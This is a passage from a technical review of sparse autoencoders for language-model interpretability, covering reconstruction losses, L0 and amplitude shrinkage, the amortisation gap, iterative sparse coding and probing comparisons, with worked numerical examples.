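The columns of $Y$ are random targets, redrawn during training, so no labels are needed. Researchers can protect particular properties by adding targets that represent them. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance.

Deshpande first tested such protection on synthetic activations in which the features to protect had low amplitudes. Deshpande reports that the median distortion on new combinations of the protected features was 25.3% lower than with squared error alone, and distortion was lower in all ten paired runs. (The median was 0.1755 with squared error alone and 0.1332 with protection, a reduction of 24.1%, so 25.3% is probably the median of the reductions in individual runs.) Protection did not increase squared error.

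Some of this gain didn't depend on choosing the right targets. The properly targeted version was only 14.1% better than a control with the protected targets shuffled across inputs, so the control also beat squared error. In a separate synthetic test with no protected features, the distortion fell by 15.5% but the squared error rose by 12.4%, so preserving more readouts can increase squared error.

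### Results on GPT-2 small

In the main experiment, Deshpande trained three pairs of autoencoders on activations from block 8 of GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens each. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, with a target of 32 active. Both autoencoders in a pair had the same starting weights and data order, but one used squared error alone and the other added the ridge term.

The ridge term lowered distortion on new activations by 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8% in the three pairs. Squared error was also lower in each pair, but only by 0.06% to 0.31%, and L0 was almost the same, so better overall reconstruction can't explain the drop in distortion. Giving the ridge term eight times as much weight cut distortion by about 24% but raised squared error by about 7%.

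The new loss clearly lowered distortion for 67% to 69% of random targets and clearly raised it for 9% to 10%. In a control experiment, whitening increased the average distortion by about 12%. By contrast, Saraswatula and Klindt found that whitening improved probing, but probes on a few latents measure something different from readouts refitted to the whole reconstruction.

The distortion also differs from what ordinary probing measures. Deshpande calculated it within groups of 128 activations, evaluating each readout on the same 128 inputs it was fitted to. In 768 dimensions, a readout without a ridge penalty could usually fit any 128 target values exactly. The targets were also random, so they don't correspond to meaningful properties. A lower distortion means that regularised fits to arbitrary targets change less, which may or may not help a probe trained to recognise, say, positive sentiment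 in new text.

Deshpande checked this with labelled properties, using one pair of autoencoders for Pythia-160M and 113 tasks in 60 groups. Probes that could use the whole reconstruction or all of the latents performed almost equally well with either loss. Probes limited to five latents were slightly worse with the new loss, by 0.0039 in AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0012 to 0.0069. A single pair trained on only 25 million tokens can't establish that the ridge term does harm, but the results show no sign of the hoped-for practical benefit.

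The new loss also failed to improve the language model's performance on indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once. The original GPT-2 small was right on 99.7% of 2,048 prompts. With reconstructed activations, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower for the new loss than for squared error in all three pairs. On ordinary text, however, the new loss kept the model's output probabilities 1% to 3% closer to the original on average, as measured by KL divergence.

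### Which losses have been tested for readability

The studies differ in what they let a probe read. Some probes had access to the reconstruction $\hat x$ or all of the latents $z$, while others had only a few latents:

| Loss, compared with plain squared error | What the probe read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised by input or variance, or unsquared | no comparison | unknown |
| Whitened | a few latents | better |
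| Whitened | $\hat x$, random targets | about 12% more distortion |
| Dominant direction removed | 20 latents | no clear change on average |
| KL fine-tuning | single latents | better for ReLU, inconsistent for TopK |
| Transcoder | a few latents | about the same |
| Logit term | no comparison with and without the term | unknown |
| Ridge term | $\hat x$, random targets | 10.6–11.4% less distortion |
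| Ridge term | $\hat x$ or all of $z$, labelled properties | no clear change |
| Ridge term | five latents, labelled properties | slightly worse |

The remaining comparisons, including most of the evidence for end-to-end training, usually use reconstruction error and the language model's predictions as measures. These don't establish which properties a probe could still read.

Most of the readability tests in the table use only a few latents, so they partly test how the autoencoder divides up concepts. If it spreads "the text is about sport" over 50 latents for individual sports, a probe on five latents will do badly even though a linear rule on all of $z$ could read the property perfectly. The most direct evidence about which features survive in the reconstruction comes from the ridge term, where a clear gain on random targets did not carry over to labelled properties.

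## Measuring which features are active and how strongly

The limits on linear readout depend on $k$, the number of features active at once. Nobody can count a language model's active features directly, so researchers usually report L0, the number of active latents in an autoencoder, instead. The autoencoder's training affects which latents are active and how large their values are.

### Frequency, amplitude and L0

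Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which latent $i$ is active, and let $m_i$ be its average value on those inputs. L0 is the sum of the frequencies:

$$\text{L0} = \sum_i p_i.$$

The amplitudes $m_i$ don't appear in it. The true number of active features is known only if an experimenter generated the activations.

L0 is an average, so 20 active latents on half the inputs and 80 on the other half give the same L0 as 50 on every input. TopK removes this variation by keeping $K$ latents whether an input has five features or 500. The BatchTopK variant keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs, but the researcher still sets the average.

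Very weak latents can inflate L0. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues note in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that L0 is sensitive to noise and that standard autoencoders have a fair number of latents with very low values. Nested features can lower L0 instead. Every dog is an animal, so an autoencoder can add the "animal" direction to its "dog" column and leave the "animal" latent off whenever a dog appears. Two features are then active but only one latent is. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it makes both L0 and the measured frequency of the "animal" feature too low.

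The frequencies of rare latents are also hard to estimate. A latent that activates on one token in a million has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of a million tokens.

Frequency and amplitude affect readout differently, so they have to be reported separately. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the effective interference between two latents as the product of three quantities: the overlap of their directions, how often they are active together, and the average product of their values when they are. Suppose two pairs of latents each have an overlap of 0.1. One pair is active together on 10% of inputs with values 1 and 1, the other on 0.1% of inputs with values 1 and 100. Both pairs have an effective interference of 0.01, but in the second pair the stronger latent adds 10 to the weaker latent's projection, which should be 1.

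### How an L1 penalty shrinks amplitudes

Consider an autoencoder with one latent, a decoder column of length one and an L1 weight of 1. If a feature has amplitude 2 and the latent has value $a$, the loss is

$$(2-a)^2 + a.$$

Its derivative, $-2(2-a)+1$, is zero at $a = 1.5$. The loss there is 1.75, compared with 2 for the correct value. For an amplitude $b$ and an L1 weight $\lambda$, the best value is

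$$a = \max(b - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature, so weak features lose the largest share of their amplitude. A feature with an amplitude below $\lambda/2$ is set to zero, so L1 distorts the count of active features as well as their amplitudes.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage in a trained autoencoder with

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat x\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat x^\top x]}.$$

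Dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ minimises the squared error, so a value below 1 indicates shrinkage. In the example, $\gamma$ is $2.25/3 = 0.75$. Comparing the lengths of $\hat x$ and $x$ would overstate shrinkage, because imperfect reconstructions have a lower mean squared length than the activations even when $\gamma$ is 1.

Their remedy, the gated autoencoder, uses one path to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path. A second reconstruction term trains that path to select useful latents, using a frozen copy of the decoder so that the penalty can't distort the dictionary. The two paths share their encoder directions, which makes the encoder equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

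On a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, the gated version had a $\gamma$ close to 1 and typically needed half as many active latents as a standard autoencoder for comparable reconstruction. Correcting the amplitudes accounted for only a small part of that improvement, because the L1 penalty had also led to worse directions. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard autoencoder's directions and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent, the shrinkage went away but reconstruction improved only a little.

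JumpReLU and TopK avoid the subtraction because they don't change the values they keep, but they can bias amplitudes upward. A weak feature passes the threshold mainly on inputs where interference increases its reading, so its recorded values tend to be too high unless the encoder compensates.

### Latents that are never active

During training, some latents stop activating on any input. A ReLU has zero slope when its output is zero, so the reconstruction loss gives such a latent no gradient and ordinary training can't revive it. Remedies include resampling, which periodically gives these latents new starting weights, and adding an auxiliary loss that pushes them back into use.

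Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw few patterns as to which training runs ended up with many dead latents. They also found that resampling raised both L0 and reconstruction quality, which made settings harder to compare.

Dead latents contribute nothing to L0, but they make a dictionary look larger than it is. They are also hard to distinguish from latents for rare features, such as a feature active on one token in a million.

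### Setting L0 too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the number of active latents, has a correct value, and that training an autoencoder with a different value changes the directions it learns. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, with fewer active latents giving a worse reconstruction.

Their smallest test used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. With L0 set to 2, a BatchTopK autoencoder learned all five directions. When the researchers started an autoencoder at the correct directions and trained it with L0 set to 1.8, the columns for the other four features each gained a positive component of feature 0. When the correlations were negative, they gained a negative component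 instead.

A simplified case shows why this reduces squared error. Suppose the autoencoder leaves feature 0's latent off to reduce L0. Feature 0 has amplitude 1 when active, and it is active on 60% of the inputs that contain feature 1 and 20% of those that don't. The best guess for its amplitude is then 0.6 when latent 1 is active and 0.2 otherwise. The decoder can produce these guesses by adding $0.2\varphi_0$ to its bias and $0.4\varphi_0$ to latent 1's column. If feature 1 is active half the time, the squared error from feature 0 falls from 0.24, the minimum for a constant guess, to 0.20. Swapping the two percentages changes the component of feature 0 in latent 1's column to $-0.4\varphi_0$.

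A larger test used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and frequencies that fell linearly from 34.5% to 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, although these frequencies add up to 9.9. With L0 set to 11, the autoencoder learned every feature. With L0 set to 18, it learned many correct directions and some mixtures. With L0 set to 5, every latent was affected. At that L0, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true directions.

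So on the usual plot of reconstruction error against L0, the correct dictionary would look worse than the wrong one. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the squared error, so gradient descent moves away from it. Correcting L0 later may not fix the dictionary. Autoencoders that started with an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 learned the right features, but those that started at 2 still had many wrong ones.

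Rajamanoharan and colleagues found related evidence in language models. They took trained dictionaries and replaced the encoder with a search algorithm limited to a chosen number of latents. When the limit was 30, a standard autoencoder's dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 gave better reconstructions than those trained at an L0 of about 30. They caution that weakly active latents may have inflated the L0 of about 100.

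### Looking for a suitable L0

In a language model the true directions are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary. Decoder columns overlap more when many of them contain a component of the same feature, so the researchers train autoencoders at several values of L0 and compute the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of columns. On the synthetic activations, this average was lowest at the true L0.

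They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used a few latents also performed best at an L0 near 200, but many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

For Gemma, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, so the method is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one. There may be no single best L0, since at an L0 of 750 in another Gemma layer, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed. JumpReLU may work better because each latent has its own threshold. On the synthetic activations, a wide range of penalty weights gave JumpReLU autoencoders an L0 close to the true value.

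Low similarity alone doesn't show that an autoencoder's directions are right, because random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.017. The measure is still useful for comparing autoencoders trained with the same method.

### Perfect reconstruction with missing features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that standard autoencoders generally shrink or lose features unless the true features are extremely sparse. They study an autoencoder with no L1 penalty and no biases, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. If the decoder has found the true directions, so that $D = \Phi$, the latents are

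$$z = \text{ReLU}(\Phi^\top\Phi b).$$

One example has three features in two dimensions. The first has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. The amplitudes $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$ produce the activation $(0.5, 0.2)$ and the latents $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. The second feature's latent is 80% smaller than its amplitude, and the third's is zero. The first feature looks strongest, although it is the weakest. Interference causes this shrinkage, so removing an L1 penalty wouldn't prevent it.

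The reconstruction is nevertheless exact. Since $x - \hat x = \Phi(b - z)$, the squared error is

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 = (b-z)^\top\Phi^\top\Phi\,(b-z).$$

Errors in the amplitudes can cancel when the decoder adds the directions. In the example, the squared error of the amplitudes is 1.28, but the squared error of the activation is zero. A better autoencoder wouldn't help, because the activation contains only the difference between the two opposite features' amplitudes.

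Cui and colleagues' general theorem is too strong as stated. According to the theorem, the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss whenever they form opposite pairs or polygons and there are at least as many latents as features. But with $2d$ latents, the autoencoder can store the positive and negative parts of each of the activation's $d$ coordinates separately and reconstruct every activation perfectly, whatever the features are. For three directions 120 degrees apart, the true dictionary reproduces only half of the activation when two features are equally active, so four latents that store the coordinates do better. A hard limit on the number of active latents could rule out this kind of solution, but the theorem's loss doesn't include one.

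The paper's recovery result applies in the limit where at most one feature is active at a time and no two directions have a positive overlap. Then the ReLU removes all the interference, and the latents equal the true amplitudes. But at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can avoid positive overlaps. Public autoencoders often have 16 or more latents per dimension, so the result doesn't cover that degree of superposition, however sparse the features are.

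### The reweighted loss

To recover features that are less sparse, Cui and colleagues weight the coordinates of the error:

$$\sum_i \gamma_i^2\,(x_i-\hat x_i)^2.$$

Coordinates that mainly carry one feature should get a larger weight $\gamma_i$ in the loss than those that mix many. The true features are unknown, so the researchers use variance as a proxy and set $\gamma_i = s_i^\alpha$, where $s_i$ is the variance of coordinate $i$. On synthetic activations with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the weighted loss recovered the true amplitudes more accurately than plain squared error when the features were not very sparse.

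They also tested variance weighting on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. With $\alpha = 1$, it raised a score for how well written explanations predict when latents are active in every layer, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. This gain is weak evidence that the autoencoders recovered more true features, because Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained autoencoders and partly random ones differed by only three points on a similar score.

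The coordinate weighting used on synthetic activations does the opposite of whitening. With $\alpha = 1$, replacing a coordinate by its average adds $s_i^3$ to the loss instead of $s_i$. In a layer with massive activations, a few coordinates would dominate the loss even more than they do under squared error.

### Scoring recovery against known features

When the true features are known, researchers can score the learned directions and the activity of the latents separately. For directions, they commonly match latents to features one to one to maximize total absolute cosine similarity, then average the similarity over the matched pairs. This score is usually called MCC, for mean correlation coefficient. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead uses MCC for the correlation between latent values and true amplitudes, and scores directions under another name.

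Each latent acts as a yes-or-no detector of whether its matched feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs and its latent is active on 150, including 90 of those 100. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, is 0.6. Recall, the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects, is 0.9. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.72. Accuracy would be 99.3%, because the feature and the latent are both off on most inputs. The $s_{95}$ measure used for the small networks is stricter, since a single wrong detection makes a whole trial fail.

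A latent's F1 score can depend on how it is matched to a feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, pair each latent with the feature closest to it in direction before computing F1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) instead describes pairing each latent with the feature whose activity correlates best with the latent's own. A latent that points along one feature but is mostly active when another feature is active could score badly by the first method and well by the second.

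SynthSAEBench provides synthetic 768-dimensional activations built from 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average. The features are correlated, and many are nested, as "dog" is within "animal". The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, so even a perfect MCC would leave three quarters of the features without a latent. At the low end of the MCC scale, a random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest feature.

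Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the activation from smaller subsets of their latents, had the best F1 and MCC despite poor explained variance. Matching pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed activations well by fitting the interference between features, without learning the features. Selecting an autoencoder by explained variance would therefore favour matching pursuit over Matryoshka, even though Matryoshka identified the features better.

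Explained variance also gives more weight to common features. In a second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, some of the 3,200 features were thousands of times as frequent as others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. L0 was set to 20, the true average, so setting L0 correctly was not enough to recover the features.

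An SAE can recover feature directions almost perfectly and still fail to identify which features are active. In the first experiment, where all features were equally frequent, TopK found almost every direction. But 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce interference with a standard deviation of about 0.45. If every active feature has amplitude 1, projecting onto the true directions and keeping the 20 largest readings would pick out only about seven of the active features, so precision and recall would both be about a third.

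### From L0 to the number of active features

For one vector, the number of active latents is exactly $k$ for the reconstruction $\hat x$. The reconstruction is by definition a weighted sum of dictionary columns plus a constant, so the readout bounds apply to it with the dictionary as the feature matrix. The activation $x$ may contain other features that are in the reconstruction error. These still interfere with a probe on $x$, but L0 doesn't include them.

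The bounds also depend on how many features are active on a particular input, which can be far more than the average (L0). The distribution of counts over many inputs would be more informative than L0, except in TopK autoencoders, where the researcher fixes the count in advance.

Latent values can improve the estimate, because interference between random directions depends on the sum of the squared amplitudes, not just on the number of active features. But biases in the latent values also bias this sum, so L1 shrinkage makes it too low.

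The conclusion about linear readout can depend on the value of L0, which is uncertain. With 32,768 random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions, equal amplitudes and a threshold of 1/2, 50 active features produce about 11 false detections per input and 200 produce about 1,460. An autoencoder with an L0 of 200 has far fewer than 1,460 active latents only because training sets its thresholds so that about 200 are active. If 200 features are in fact active, a linear rule can identify them reliably only if most are weak compared with the ones being read, or if features that occur together interfere less than random directions would.

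## Probes, trained encoders and iterative sparse coding compared

An autoencoder's one-pass encoder is less accurate than an algorithm that solves for each input's sparse code separately, and this difference in accuracy is called the *amortisation gap*. A wrong dictionary also causes errors, and researchers disagree about which problem matters more.

### Why one pass cannot be exact

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the amortisation gap is never zero under superposition. They assume more features than dimensions, codes with up to $k \ge 2$ active features, and a feature matrix with the restricted isometry property. Under these assumptions, a nonlinear algorithm could recover every code, but a linear map followed by a ReLU cannot.

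Suppose it could. Let $M = E\Phi$, so that $M_{ij}$ is the response of latent $i$ to feature $j$, and let $a_i$ be the latent's constant term. The proof leaves out the constant, but including it doesn't change the result:

1. When no feature is active, latent $i$ must be zero, so $a_i \le 0$.
2. When feature $i$ is active alone with amplitude 1, the latent must be 1, so $M_{ii} + a_i = 1$.
3. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active with amplitude 1, latent $i$ must still be 1, so $M_{ii} + M_{ij} + a_i = 1$ and therefore $M_{ij} = 0$.
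4. $M$ is then a diagonal matrix with entries of at least 1, so its rank is $F$. But its rank can't exceed $d$, which is smaller.

The same argument applies to TopK and JumpReLU, which don't change the values they keep. The argument fails if only one feature is ever active, because the third step requires two.

The theorem doesn't show how large the gap is. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it concerns exact recovery of every possible code, whereas earlier positive results for one-pass encoders allow small errors or cover only typical codes. When few features are active in thousands of dimensions, the gap may be negligible.

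*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) considers independent on-or-off features with noise in the activation. If a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum gives the correct probability that the feature is active. The paper compares this to wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof makes rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the grass is no different, and a fixed weighted sum can't fully capture this dependence.

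### Iterative thresholding by hand

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, looks for the nonnegative code $b$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-\Phi b\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i b_i.$$

It starts from $b = 0$ and repeats the update

$$b \leftarrow \text{ReLU}\big(b + \eta\,\Phi^\top(x-\Phi b) - \eta\lambda\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The first update gives $\text{ReLU}(\eta\Phi^\top x - \eta\lambda)$, which is just what a ReLU encoder with those weights would compute. Later updates use the residual $x - \Phi b$, the part of the activation that the current code doesn't explain.

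Take the three directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ again, and suppose only feature 2 is active, with amplitude 1. The activation is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and its projections onto the three directions are 0.6, 1 and −0.28. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the code changes as follows:

| Update | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0 |
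| 3 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| limit | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

After the first update, the code reconstructs $(0.52, 0.36)$ and leaves a residual of $(0.08, 0.44)$. The residual's projection is 0.40 onto feature 2 and 0.08 onto feature 1. Feature 2's coefficient therefore grows, while the penalty gradually reduces feature 1's to zero. L1 shrinkage makes feature 2's final coefficient 0.9 instead of 1.

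Projection onto $(1, 0)$ can't distinguish this input from one where only feature 1 is active, with amplitude 0.6, because it gives 0.6 for both. ISTA can, because for the second input it converges to 0.5 for feature 1 and zero for the others. An encoder could instead read feature 1 with the vector $(1, -0.75)$, which gives zero for feature 2 but 1.2 for feature 3.

Iterative sparse coding can still return the wrong features. If features 2 and 3 are both active with amplitude 1, the activation is $(1.2, 0)$, and ISTA returns feature 1 alone with amplitude 1.1, because feature 1 explains the activation with a smaller penalty than the two active features do. The three directions are too close together for the compressed-sensing guarantee to apply.

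FISTA is a version of ISTA with momentum, which makes it converge faster. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to 300 updates per input, and the computation needed for each update grows with the square of the dictionary size.

### How much better inference helps

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic activations with 16 features, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. They scored each method by the average correlation between latent values and true amplitudes, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to scale.

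Among encoders trained directly on the true codes, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one. When the true dictionary was supplied instead, the hidden layer raised the score by nearly 10%, and optimising each input's code separately gave the best score.

When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which optimises the codes and the dictionary together, scored over 10% higher than the other methods. But optimising only the codes, using the autoencoder's dictionary, gave about the same score as the autoencoder. Better inference therefore helped little without a better dictionary, even in the paper that established the amortisation gap.

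O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 small and tested how accurately written explanations of the latents predicted when they were active. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and an iterative method. They suspect that poor tuning lowered the iterative method's score.

### Combinations missing from the training data

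Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the methods still work when familiar features occur in new combinations. In their main experiments, ten features are active on each input, with amplitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1. Feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during testing. A logistic probe on each method's codes predicts whether feature 1 has an amplitude above 0.5.

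They compared the following methods:

- FISTA with the true feature matrix, which serves as an oracle
- DL-FISTA, which alternates between inferring codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary
- autoencoders with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit encoders
- FISTA on a trained autoencoder's dictionary, starting either from zero or from the autoencoder's latents
- a linear probe on the activations

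The oracle predicted the label with about 97% accuracy on the new combinations for every number of features from 50 to 10,000, so the activations contained enough information to predict it. With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA reached 92% accuracy, compared with 83% for the linear probe. Its amplitude correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. Autoencoder latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

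Replacing the encoder with FISTA made little difference for most autoencoders. Their amplitude correlations stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, whereas DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95. With 5,000 features, tuning the sparsity penalty raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders, still far below the oracle's 0.95.

This is because the learned dictionaries were inaccurate. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35, and random directions might do about as well. The paper's formula gives about 125 dimensions here, and among 5,000 random directions in that space, the one nearest to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with it. The ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 latents per input, of which only about one matched an active feature.

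Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude from these results that dictionary learning is the bottleneck. However, the failure at large sizes may be partly due to a lack of data. The scaling experiments used 5,000 training inputs, so each feature was active only about five times when there were 10,000 features, compared with 100 times when there were 500. In a separate experiment with 100 features, DL-FISTA's correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 when each feature was active 100 times instead of 10.

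The autoencoders in that experiment still performed poorly with more data. With up to 100,000 inputs, the ReLU and TopK versions levelled off at correlations of about 0.35 to 0.45, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1.

A larger encoder didn't solve the problem of new feature combinations either. In a test with three features in two dimensions, an extra encoder layer made recovery almost perfect on familiar combinations. On a combination absent from training, the autoencoder assigned every input to one of the familiar combinations. A trained encoder can learn which features usually occur together, whereas FISTA uses only the dictionary and the current input.

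### Encoder or dictionary?

The two papers are compatible. O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder is suboptimal even with a perfect dictionary, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues find that most trained autoencoders' dictionaries are too poor for better inference to help.

The encoder can still be the weaker part. With 100 features, the TopK autoencoder's directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, but only about half of its active latents were correct. FISTA on the same dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 on the new combinations. In the experiment on training-set size, the autoencoder's own latents reached only about half that, even on familiar combinations. The paper is inconsistent about larger numbers of features. One passage gives TopK's cosine as above 0.9 throughout, while another gives it as much lower at 5,000 features. The appendix also attributes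 part of the gap to the encoder.

We can't tell whether the original encoder caused a bad dictionary by replacing that encoder after training. Vafaii and colleagues point out that the inferred code determines how training updates the dictionary. If the encoder assigns part of feature 2 to latent 1, the update pulls latent 1's dictionary column towards feature 2. A poor encoder could therefore be the original cause even when the finished dictionary is the bottleneck.

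Vafaii and colleagues built BeFOND, a method with no trained encoder, to improve both inference and learning. It repeatedly reduces the evidence for a latent when other latents already explain the activation, and it adjusts dictionary updates so that rare features don't learn more slowly than common ones. On Gemma-2-2B, with 524,000 latents, it matched the Gemma Scope autoencoders at sparse probing after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with their 8 billion. Because BeFOND changes both inference and learning, this comparison can't separate their effects.

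More powerful inference can also give worse results. The matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed activations well by fitting interference, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest on this basis that expressive encoders overfit easily. This could explain why the simple encoder has been so hard to beat in practice.

### Probing language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers compare how well probes predict labelled properties. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The autoencoder probes used up to 128 latents, the ones whose average values differed most between the two classes. The probes on raw activations used logistic regression and four other methods.

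Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression on raw activations did better on average than the autoencoder probes in every setting they tested: plentiful data, scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test texts. To simulate a researcher who can choose among methods, they also chose the probe that performed best on validation data for each task. With plentiful data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including autoencoder probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance.

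A stronger baseline removed much of an apparent gain for autoencoder probes. These probes won 2.2% of tasks at first, and 19.6% when they used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Their share fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probe could also combine information across tokens.

A latent can be too narrow. One latent for "living room" detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test texts into French, where the latent wasn't active on the phrase at all. Running FISTA on the same dictionary wouldn't necessarily help, because the dictionary may represent the French phrase with a different column.

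These results don't establish that the latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give probes only a small advantage. The autoencoder probes also used only a limited set of latents.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on eight text-classification datasets. The average test accuracies were:

| Model | Raw activations | Autoencoder | DL-FISTA |
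|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 2,048 latents | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 latents | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets and raw activations on six. Its average lead over raw activations was 0.17 percentage points on both models, which on Pythia is about as large as the variation between training runs. The test texts also resembled the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public natural-language benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from training, so their main result from synthetic data remains untested on language models.

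### Iterations inside the autoencoder

Vompa combines the two approaches in IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding. A TopK encoder makes the first estimate, and the autoencoder then refines it several times with

$$z \leftarrow \text{TopKReLU}\big(z + \eta_t D^\top(x - c - Dz)\big),$$

where TopKReLU keeps the $K$ largest values and sets any negative ones to zero. Training learns a step size $\eta_t$ for each iteration, along with the dictionary. Unlike ISTA, the update doesn't subtract a fixed amount from every latent, so there is no L1 shrinkage.

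In tests with 1,024 synthetic features in 128 dimensions, Vompa used the refinement to recover features beyond the limits of a linear readout. The results on real models were mixed. Vompa trained autoencoders with 32 active latents on CLIP, an image model, and Qwen3-4B, then measured how much each model's loss rose when reconstructions replaced its activations:

| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, increase in loss | Qwen3-4B, increase in loss |
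|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, no iterations | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 iterations | 75.8% | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 iterations | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Vompa attributes matching pursuit's lead on Qwen to a few very large amplitudes, which the method subtracts before looking for smaller ones. All five autoencoders explained about 99.9% of the variance on Qwen, but Delisle and Tan showed that one dominant direction can produce such a score even when an autoencoder misses a third of the remaining variance. Vompa's tests on real models also measure only reconstruction and model loss, so they don't show whether the iterations make features easier to read.

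### Low error with the wrong dictionary

A wrong dictionary can go unnoticed because squared error may not penalise it at all. Suppose there are two features with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and nonnegative amplitudes, and an autoencoder learns the columns

$$d_1 = (0.71, 0.71), \quad d_2 = (0.71, -0.71), \quad d_3 = (-0.71, 0.71).$$

None of these is a true feature direction. An ordinary encoder that computes $\text{ReLU}(D^\top x)$ still reconstructs every activation exactly, up to rounding error. Feature 1 alone activates latents 1 and 2, feature 2 alone activates latents 1 and 3, and both features together at equal strength activate only latent 1.

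FISTA wouldn't fix this. Only $d_1$ and $d_2$ together can build $(1, 0)$ from nonnegative amounts of these columns without wasted cancellation, so FISTA activates the same two latents. No encoder can produce a latent whose column is feature 1's direction, because the dictionary has no such column.

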